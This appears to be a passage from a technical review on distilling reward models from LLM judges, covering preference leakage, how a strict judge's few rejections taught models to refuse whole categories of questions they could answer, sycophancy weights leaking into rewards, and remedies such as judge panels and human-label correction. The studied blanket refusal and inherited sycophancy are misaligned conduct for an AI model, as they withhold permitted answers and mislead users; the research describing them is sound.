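The last row is the most relevant to distillation, because the judges influenced those chatbots only through their labels. The score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%. Since a DPO model has an implied reward, this result suggests that labels alone can pass on a little of a judge's preferences. Those preferences could be for something other than the judge's own writing. If GPT-4o rates lists higher than Gemini does, a chatbot trained on GPT-4o's labels will write more lists and get higher scores from GPT-4o, even if neither judge has a special preference for its own writing.

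I know of no study that shows preference leakage in a distilled reward model. Li and colleagues used prompted language models as judges in all their main experiments. The arithmetic above suggests that a reward model distilled from GPT-4o could overrate chatbots trained on GPT-4o's answers, because those chatbots write in the style that GPT-4o's labels favored. If so, a team that uses GPT-4o to write training answers, label preference pairs and compare the finished chatbots would introduce the same bias at every stage, and would mistake it for improvement in its own tests.

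## Which mistakes about content spread to new questions?

When a judge gets a single fact wrong, the error mostly stays with that question. When it wrongly rejects most answers to a recognisable kind of question, the model trained on its verdicts can give up on all questions of that kind, even after only a dozen rejections. The best evidence comes from language models that learned directly from a judge's verdicts. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a distilled reward model, but experiments with deliberately altered labels suggest that reward models also spread content errors to new questions.

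### Answer or abstain

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each of the 814 runs used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others. The grader was an answer key, an LLM judge, or an artificial grader with errors placed by hand. Its verdict set the reward directly, without a reward model.

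Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer everything. To teach them to abstain, the researchers raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of answers.

Such a strict judge has to make mistakes. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's answers were right before training. A judge that accepts 35% of answers must therefore reject at least 58% of the right ones, however much factual information it has learned. That information and the judge's biases affect only which right answers it rejects.

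### Mistakes about single answers

A model trained with a lenient judge learns to give some of the wrong answers the judge accepts, but mostly on the questions where those answers earned a reward. When a model answered a training question wrong, the judge that had trained it rewarded the answer 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

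One of the artificial graders made errors with no pattern. It used a formula to turn each question and answer into an arbitrary number, and accepted a wrong answer if the number fell in a range covering 35% of cases. After the models were trained, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. The models had memorised which answers it accepted, much as reward models can memorise mislabelled pairs.

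Correct verdicts on single facts hardly spread either. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. They sampled 32 answers per question and had the untrained model abstain where the fewest answers agreed, as often as the trained model did. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge could see the correct answers scored 1.0 above. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

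This makes the result on wrong answers less reassuring. If distilled reward models behave the same way, they lose most of the judge's knowledge of individual facts along with its individual mistakes.

### Twelve verdicts about former states

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected eleven of those twelve. For example, the judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic but rejected it because its threshold was about 98%.

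The researchers then tested the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals. After training with this judge, it refused to answer 98% of those, but only 1% of the present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the knowledge. With three other judges at the same strictness, Llama refused 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals it could name before training. Qwen refused 53% to 82% across the four judges.

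Some of this loss comes from strictness alone. Yue and Vance trained other models with an answer key that also marked right answers wrong at random, and compared runs that abstained about equally often. With random rejections, Llama refused about 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%. Random rejections can therefore account for roughly half of Llama's loss at the strictest setting.

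The comparison is clearer at a looser threshold, where the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. At that threshold, Llama refused 42% of the former-state capitals after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, compared with 4% to 5% with random rejections. But single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges, Llama refused 3% and 7%.

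To find out whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance took the judge out of training. They turned its rejections into a fixed list of questions on which the grader would reject right answers, then changed only the entries for the twelve former-state capitals. They did this with the Mistral judge's rejections at the strictest setting and with the Qwen judge's at the looser one:

| List of rejections | Rejected of the twelve | Llama refuses new former-state capitals | Qwen refuses them |
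|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Looser | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Looser | 12 | 90% | not tested |

With the looser list, changing twelve of the 750 verdicts from accept to reject raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. The three runs with the twelve answers accepted gave 0%, 1% and 13%, and the three with them rejected gave 79%, 93% and 100%. Even with so few runs, this is strong evidence that these verdicts caused the loss. With the strict list and all twelve accepted, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%, so other rejections on that list must also have mattered. In every row, the models refused at most 6% of present-day capitals.

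Twelve verdicts can have this effect, just as a few hundred pairs created a preference for lists, because little else in the training data bears on the feature. The effect also depends on which questions the rejections fall on. One artificial grader rejected whole kinds of question, but none about capitals. Models trained with it abstained on 66% to 72% of ordinary test questions, yet refused at most 2% of questions about former-state capitals. Another grader rejected about as many right answers as the Mistral judge, but on randomly chosen questions. With that grader, Llama refused 95% of questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day capitals, so it had become more likely to refuse questions about capitals in general.

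A team could easily miss a loss like this. With the looser list, Llama abstained on 8% of ordinary test questions when the twelve answers were accepted and on 6% when they were rejected. Only 11 of the 750 test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, and refusing all of them lowers the reward by 0.7 points out of 100. The measured drop was larger, at 2.6 points, but it doesn't show which questions the model now refuses.

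Yue and Vance found a second such category, questions of the form "In what country is X?" They tested it on 2,569 new PopQA questions, counting only those the untrained model had almost always answered correctly. Llama refused 83% of these after training with the strict judges, 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the looser threshold, however, models trained with the judges refused no more often than those trained with random rejections.

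### Why the models went further than their judges

The trained models often followed a firm rule where the judge had rejected only some answers. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with it refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Depending on the judge, trained Llama models also refused to give 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

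The reward scheme probably explains much of this. Suppose a model can tell only whether a question is about a former state. Its average reward for answering is then the share of answers the judge accepts, while refusing always earns 0.5. If the judge accepts 16% of answers about former states and 54% of answers about present-day states, the model does best by refusing every question about former states and answering every question about present-day ones.

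This may also be why only four rejections had such a large effect. With four of the twelve right answers rejected, answering was still rewarded on about 8 of the 17 training questions on former states, slightly under half. But the threshold can't fully explain the results, because at the looser setting the OLMo judge rejected five of the twelve and Llama refused only 7% of the new capitals. Qwen usually refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected, so a model doesn't always exaggerate its judge's errors.

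### A bias without a style cue

A systematic bias can be triggered by a recognisable feature of the question instead of the answer. For example, a language model can recognise that "What is the capital of Yugoslavia?" is about a former state, even though the question's style is ordinary. A judge that keeps rejecting right answers to such questions is therefore biased in the same sense as one that favours long answers.

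Other papers define systematic errors differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines systematic errors as a function of the question and the answer together. This definition would include the errors of the artificial grader with the arbitrary formula, since that grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, although no model could apply the formula to a new question.

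For predicting what a student inherits, it is more useful to ask whether the student can recognise the pattern. Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions, and the results mostly follow this rule:

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by an arbitrary formula | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
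| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on eight kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Rejections by real judges are in the middle of the table. Most of their effect stayed on the training questions, so the former-state capitals are an extreme case.

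Egashira and colleagues found that wrongly rejected answers can do much less harm than wrongly accepted ones. They trained models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the grader rejected right answers written in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. When the grader instead rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote code with made-up output and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

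The two studies are compatible because a model can avoid a format penalty by writing the same answer differently, but it can't change whether a question concerns a former state. In Yue and Vance's setup, it could also always get half the reward by refusing.

### What would change with a reward model

If a judge marks down every definite answer about Austria-Hungary equally, the penalty cancels when a preference pair compares "Vienna" with "Budapest". The penalty can change the preference when the pair compares "Vienna" with "I don't know" or a heavily hedged answer, because only "Vienna" is marked down.

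Suppose the judge prefers "I don't know" to the right capital in 60% of such pairs. The best-fitting reward model scores refusal 0.41 higher, which reproduces the 60% rate. But if it applies that gap to questions about all former states, it ranks refusal first every time, so using the scores to choose between answers exaggerates the judge's preference. A chatbot trained to raise its score will likewise tend to refuse every time.

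This doubt would not show up in a preference dataset without refusals, but such a dataset could pass on other errors about content. For example, if a judge regularly marked historical city names as wrong, a reward model could learn to prefer modern names for every period.

These are predictions. The tasks in Yue and Vance's study were short factual questions, and a penalty kept the trained models close to their original behaviour. In three smaller models, the judges' rejections also spread, but more weakly. Yue and Vance considered a second task, in which models answer or refuse open-ended requests. They trained no models on it because the judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories. Judges may have fewer blind spots of this kind in open-ended chat.

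### Altered labels in trained reward models

Reward models can carry an error about content well beyond the category where they learned it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two finished 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer always labelled as better. Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in the 799 test pairs. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from other fields, which included law, careers and home safety. After training on financial pairs, it did so in 97%.

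A control model trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs, so further training alone doesn't explain the reversal. The harmful labels lowered the reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 by only about 5 points. Ordinary language models trained on the same harmful pairs changed less. The Llama chatbot that the reward model was built on assigned a higher likelihood to the harmful answer in at most 71% of pairs.

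In Yue and Vance's experiments, by contrast, the judges' refusals to accept capitals of former states barely affected how the model scored present-day capitals. The training data probably explain the difference. Yue and Vance's 750 questions included 125 other questions about capitals, and the judges accepted most of the right answers to those, so the model could learn that the refusals didn't extend to all capitals. Every pair in Puri and Prakash's further training favoured harmful advice, so nothing in the data limited that preference to medicine. A real judge's labels would contain many counterexamples, because no ordinary judge prefers harmful advice every time.

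Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, studied something closer to a partly biased judge. They had language models read a description of a person and recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then changed a growing share of the non-stereotypical choices to stereotypical ones and trained five reward models further on 400 of the resulting pairs. Each reward model selected the answers used to train a chatbot. The more choices the researchers had changed, the more often the chatbots gave stereotypical recommendations for new people, and the bias also spread to film recommendations. The researchers added this bias themselves and measured it only in the chatbots, so the study doesn't show how strongly each reward model had learned it.

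The same paper has one result from judges' own labels. Gaebler and colleagues asked three language models to rank responses according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They then fitted a reward to each model's rankings, as a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. This looks like a judge's bias passing into a reward, but each model also produced the behaviour scores and wrote most of the responses it ranked, so the rankings weren't the only thing that differed between the three fits.

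Evidence on dialect and values is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language in reward models and estimates how much of it their training data contained. Because that estimate concerns the responses, it can't show whether an LLM judge's labels caused the bias. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, the labels passed on a fondness for a particular animal, again with no separate reward model.

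### A test for distilled reward models

An experiment could adapt the twelve verdicts to preference pairs. Researchers would collect several hundred trivia questions, including about twenty on the capitals of former states, and pair each correct answer once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know". They would train one reward model on labels from an answer key and another on a strict judge's labels. They would train two more on the judge's labels with only the former-state verdicts changed, so that they all favour the correct answer for one model and all go against it for the other. As a further control, they would reverse the same number of labels on randomly chosen questions.

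Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some preferences from pretraining, so each version needs several runs and at least two base models. The test would use the capitals of other former states, and present-day capitals to see where the effect stops. If the twenty verdicts determine how the reward model ranks answers about hundreds of unseen states, doubts about a topic carry over through distillation.

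The researchers should record the score gaps as well as the rankings. If a gap were much larger than the judge's preference implies, that would mean the reward model itself amplifies the doubt. Training a chatbot on each reward model would then show how much more the doubt grows in that last step.

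## Which remedies act on which kind of error?

More labels, repeated verdicts and noise-corrected losses mostly reduce errors that a reward model would average out anyway. They leave a length bias in place, because every extra verdict comes from a judge with the same preference. To reduce that bias, a team needs information that the judge's verdicts don't contain, such as pairs in which the padded answer loses, a second labeller with different biases, or some human labels. Even then, correcting one bias can push the trained chatbot towards another flaw.

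| Remedy | Idiosyncratic errors | Length, style and other systematic biases |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs | Average out | No change |
| Repeated verdicts | Less run-to-run noise, same stable mistakes | No change |
| Soft labels | Less run-to-run noise, same stable mistakes | No change |
| Label smoothing | Less memorising of wrong labels | No change |
| Noise-corrected loss | Score gaps return to full size | The bias returns to full size too |
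| Only confident verdicts | Fewer | Can become more concentrated |
| Panel of judges | Fewer, unless the judges share them | Close to the typical judge's bias |
| Random or two-order labelling | Little change | Removes most position bias, no others |
| Counterfactual training pairs | Little change | Less of the chosen bias, with a risk of overshooting |
| Agreement with a second labeller | Fewer | Depends on the second labeller's bias |
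| Correction with human labels | Some added noise | Less of any bias that the human labels reveal |

### Why noise remedies don't touch a length bias

Consider a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, with each verdict an independent draw. A student trained on many such verdicts gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.41. The noise remedies change this bonus as follows:

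| Training labels | Average label for the longer answer | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per pair | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Soft labels | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| One verdict, 10% label smoothing | 0.58 | 0.32 |

If clear answers also win 60% of comparisons with vague answers of the same length, each remedy changes the bonus for clarity by the same amount as the bonus for length, so the student still rewards the two equally.

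Majority votes make the judge's usual preference win more often, whether or not that preference is right. They are also a poor use of money if unlabelled pairs are plentiful. In this example, five pairs with one verdict each provide about 1.5 times as much evidence about a general rule as one pair labelled with the majority verdict of five.

Soft labels, which Lee and colleagues used, avoid the randomness of drawing a single verdict. But a judge that assigns 95% probability to the wrong railway date still gives the wrong answer a soft label of 0.95.

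Label smoothing trains the student towards a target such as 0.9 instead of 1. This shrinks preferences by the same formula as reversing 10% of labels at random, so it can't undo noise. It does reduce the benefit of memorising a wrong label, because the loss on that pair is lowest at a reward gap of 2.2 instead of continuing to fall as the gap grows.

A noise-corrected loss does undo the shrinkage. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss for the recorded winner, $\ell'$ the loss with the winner and loser swapped, and $e$ the noise rate. The corrected loss is

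$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e}$$

Averaging over the random reversals gives the loss for the clean label a weight of $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$ and the loss for the opposite label a weight of $-e(1-e) + e(1-e) = 0$. Dividing the average by $1-2e$ gives the loss on clean labels.

The correction also restores the length bias. If random noise reverses 20% of the judge's verdicts, longer answers win 56% of comparisons instead of 60%, and their bonus falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The correction raises it back to its original value.

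The noise rate $e$ must exclude the judge's systematic errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the judge was wrong on 25% of them, but only 11 of those 25 percentage points were random for the student. If the team set $e$ to 25%, the loss would treat a response that wins 80% of comparisons as if it won 110%, and the score gap would grow without limit.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that aims to identify wrong labels during training. Its loss function reduces a pair's influence when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the pair's label, and the method periodically drops the pairs with the highest loss. In tests with DPO-style training, reversing 40% of the labels lowered the chatbot's win rate by at most 4%.

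The method of dropping high-loss pairs assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If most labels favour long answers, the student will have the highest loss on pairs in which a short answer wins, so the method could remove the examples that contradict the bias.

### Why confident verdicts can be worse

Teams often keep only the pairs on which the judge is confident. This removes many labels that were close to random, but a judge can also be confident because one answer is much longer.

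The biased judge from the section on ceilings gives length and quality equal weight and is right on 75% of pairs. If a team keeps only the half of the pairs with the largest difference in the judge's scores, the share of correct labels rises from 75% to 87.5%, and so does the share of pairs that the longer answer wins. The student still learns to weight length and quality equally, so its accuracy on unfiltered pairs stays at 75%. The filter also creates a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality in the training pairs, which makes it easier for a small student to rely on length alone.

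A judge can be more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Averaging over both answer orders lowered the judges' agreement with human labels from 48.3% of pairs to 45.6%, because position bias had been masking some of the length bias. The judges' confidence scored 0.431 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Most training pairs are less adversarial than these, but a team should check its judge's confident verdicts against human labels before discarding the less confident ones.

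### How many votes is a panel worth?

A panel would be a good remedy if its judges made independent mistakes. Let $v$ be the variance of one judge's errors and $r$ the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The average over $k$ judges then has a variance of $v\,(1+(k-1)r)/k$. Independent judges would need a panel of only

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

to achieve the same variance. As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/r$, so with $r = 0.391$ no panel is worth more than about 2.6 independent judges.

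In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were so correlated that the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority label from 100 human annotators. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best judge. On a similar dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

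Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Some of these items divide people too, but even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine-judge panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On preference pairs from RewardBench, it was equivalent to 2.0.

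In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made a panel of ten judges by giving five small open models two prompts each. The judges' errors had a lower correlation of 0.206, so the panel was worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

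A panel can have a higher number of effective votes and still be less accurate. On the same 400 pairs, the majority of those three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time. The ten small judges had 3.75 effective votes on these pairs, but their majority was right only 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong.

The formula also doesn't distinguish shared biases from shared one-off mistakes. If all nine judges have the wrong railway date, the student learns little from that one pair. A shared preference for length does much more harm. Suppose three judges give length 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 times as much weight as quality and make no random errors. Their majority verdict always matches the middle judge's, so the student can reach at most 85%. With the least biased judge alone, it could reach up to about 94%.

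Keeping only pairs on which most judges agree doesn't remove the errors that those judges share. When Hossain and colleagues trained small chatbots with DPO on data that contained such errors, the models separated good answers from bad ones by a smaller margin once 20% of the labels were wrong. Any change in their accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Training pairs in which the favoured feature loses

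A team that knows which feature its judge favours can add counterfactual pairs to the training set. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, for example by inserting jargon, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They then trained the finished reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

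Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected them.

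This design is likely to overshoot because the feature appears only in losing answers. Suppose 10,000 otherwise equal pairs have a list in one answer, and the answer with the list wins 60% of them. Adding 2,000 pairs in which the list loses lowers its win rate to 50% and its bonus to zero. Adding 4,000 instead lowers the win rate to 43%, and the student learns a penalty of 0.29.

Adding the feature to winners and losers equally often would avoid this problem but would reduce the bias much more slowly. In the same example, 2,000 balanced pairs would lower the bonus only from 0.41 to 0.34. The one-sided design therefore seems better when a bias is large, as long as the team adds pairs in small batches and stops when the student agrees with people on separate test pairs.

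### A second labeller

A team can remove some of a judge's errors by adding a second judge and keeping only the pairs on which the two judges agree. How much this helps with a bias depends on which way the second judge is biased.

Suppose the first judge gives length as much weight as quality, and the second gives it half as much. They agree on 90% of pairs, and 84% of those labels are correct. A student trained on those pairs gives length a weight between the two judges' weights, which limits its accuracy to 80%. With the second judge alone, the limit would have been 85%.

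The result is much better if the biases point in opposite directions. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on length, the two judges agree on 70% of pairs, all of those labels are correct, and the student approaches 100% accuracy. Judges with opposite biases may exist, since Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding while their 2026 judges penalised it. But GPT-3.5 Turbo makes many other mistakes, so filtering with it would discard many good labels.

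In the study of teacher preference bias described earlier, keeping only the labels on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed barely changed how often GPT-4's students wrongly preferred bad answers by GPT-4. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small DPO model on the pairs where the two teachers agreed, used it to score all the pairs, and dropped those where the winner didn't outscore the loser by enough. The second teacher then listed serious flaws in both answers and revised GPT-4's written feedback.

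The whole procedure raised the student's accuracy on GPT-4's bad answers from 18.2% to 39.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second teacher, and to 37.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. Both results are still worse than guessing, and the 39.1% depends heavily on the margin cutoff, since a looser cutoff gave 27.7% and a stricter one 23.9%. A reward model that trains only on labels could use the filter but not the revised feedback, and the feedback probably contributed most of the improvement.

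### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Counterfactual pairs help only with biases the team has already identified. Human labels can also reveal unknown biases, because they show where the judge differs from people, whatever the reason.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. They begin with the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the model's weights. If a training step uses only $N$ judge labels, the expected squared error of its gradient is

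$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

Here $B$ is the difference between the gradients that unlimited judge labels and unlimited human labels would give, and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the judge-label gradient across pairs. Only the second term shrinks with more labels. If $B^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma_f^2 = 4$, the error is 0.08 with 100 labels and 0.0404 with 10,000, and never falls below 0.04.

Each training step of their method goes as follows:

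1. Take a batch of $n$ pairs with human labels and a larger batch of $N$ pairs without them. The judge labels all the pairs.
2. Compute the gradient $g_h$ from the human labels, $g_j$ from the judge's labels on the same $n$ pairs, and $G_j$ from the judge's labels on the larger batch.
3. Update the reward model with the mixture $\hat g = a\,g_h + b\,G_j + (1-a-b)\,g_j$.
4. Adjust $a$ and $b$ to lower the estimated error of the next step.

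With $a = b = 1$, the mixture is $G_j + (g_h - g_j)$, the judge's gradient on the large batch plus the average human gradient minus the judge's on the small batch. Adding this difference removes the bias. For other values of $a$, the remaining bias is $(1-a)B$.

Suppose the judge gives a rambling answer a 0.9 chance of being better than a short one, but a person chooses the short one, which makes the human label 0. The Bradley-Terry gradient depends on the label only through the predicted probability minus the label, so the correction pushes the rambling answer's score down with a strength of 0.9, the difference between the two labels. If this happens often, the student's bonus for length falls, even though nobody has specified length as the error to correct.

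A full correction is noisy when there are few human labels. With unlimited judge labels, the value of $a$ that minimises the squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $S$ is the part of the variance in the human-label gradient that the judge's labels can't explain. With $B^2 = 0.04$, $S = 2$ and 50 human labels, $a^*$ is 0.5 and the error is 0.02, half of what either the judge's labels or the full correction would give. With 450 human labels, $a^*$ rises to 0.9.

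At $a = 0.5$, half of the judge's bias remains. This is the best compromise for a single step, but over thousands of steps random errors partly cancel and the bias does not, because it has the same direction at every step. A team that mainly wants to remove bias should probably use a stronger correction than the formula gives. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias during training.

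They tested the method by training only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork preference data, whose original labels they treated as human. In the main experiment, they simulated the judge's labels by randomly reversing 5 to 20% of the original ones. With 20% reversed and original labels available for only 1% of pairs, the method reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a correction that removes all bias and 64% for training on those original labels alone.

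Random reversals are a weak test of a method against bias. A second experiment is more relevant. It used labels from small reward models that tended to err on verbosity and formatting, with original labels for 5% of pairs:

| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Both kinds pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
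| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align had the highest accuracy with every teacher, but two results are reasons for caution. The random teacher's labels agreed with the original ones no more often than chance, yet they apparently raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than the teacher's knowledge, perhaps steadier training or variation between runs. With the best teacher, the student was six points less accurate than the teacher.

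The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the students became less biased towards long or formatted answers. None of the teachers was a prompted LLM judge. The method is promising for distillation, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces the biases a student inherits from an LLM judge.

Human labels can also help a team read the judge's internal state. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on each judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a pair. On the adversarial pairs where the judges' verdicts were right less than half the time, the classifier was 84.6% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 68.6% when the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, so it had learned more than a preference for short answers.

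They then used a simpler version of the classifier to label training pairs for DPO. In one test on these adversarial pairs, a chatbot preferred the right answer 46.3% of the time when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the classifier's labels, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On another benchmark, the classifier's labels gave a gain of only 1 to 3 points. The method needs access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

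### When the pressure moves to another flaw

A simple way to reduce length bias is to subtract a length penalty from the trained reward model's score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace length bias with another bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response.

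With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open trivia questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

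The researchers argue that hedging takes words and lowers reward model scores, so a chatbot under pressure to be brief drops its hedges first. This fits the finding by Fein and colleagues that expressions of uncertainty lower a correct answer's score. But it may not explain most of the damage. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed. In that case, the penalty was too strong, and the rise in confidence was a side effect.

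Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published calibration method that removes the correlation between length and score across a whole dataset. It cut the average correlation over five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, where teams use the scores, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers in general chat, and all five favoured longer ones on school maths. In one case, the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring maths answer fell by 3.6 points.

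They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even with perfect knowledge of quality. Their proof uses four chatbots trained with the same corrected reward model. The reward model's test results are identical in all four cases, but the training outcomes range from a real improvement to a loss of quality because the chatbots start with different habits.

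One proposed test of a corrected reward model is to run it as a team would use it, either to pick the best of several answers or in a short reinforcement learning run. The team would do this with at least two chatbots from different families and report the changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. None of the 30 published methods surveyed in the same work provides all the evidence needed to show that a correction worked. The proposed test covers only the flaws that a team chooses to measure, so it can still miss a shift to an unmeasured one.

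### An order for the audit

A team can combine these remedies in five steps:

1. **Measure the judge.** Collect human labels for pairs like those in the training set, and keep some of them aside for testing. Run the repeat, swap and editing tests described earlier. With 400 edited pairs, a preference of 55% for the padded version is two standard errors from neutral.
2. **Correct what is patterned.** Randomise the answer order. Add counterfactual pairs for the biases that the tests found, and use human labels to correct the ones that nobody has identified. Spend money on repeated verdicts only if new pairs are scarce.
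3. **Train two reward models.** Give one the corrected labels and the other the judge's original labels, with the same base model and settings. Without the second model, the team can't tell what the correction changed.
4. **Test both models.** Use new counterfactual pairs and the human labels kept aside, not the judge's own labels. Then let each model pick the best of several answers, and check whether the picks have become more confident, more flattering or less accurate.
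5. **Compare each model's bias with the judge's.** Win rates can exaggerate a small bias and noise shrinks score gaps, so it is better to ask how much padding makes up for one clear factual mistake, for the judge and for each student. If the student trained on the original labels needs about as much padding as the judge, it has probably inherited the bias. If it needs much less, the extra bias comes from the base model, the pool of answers or the training process, and a better judge won't remove it.
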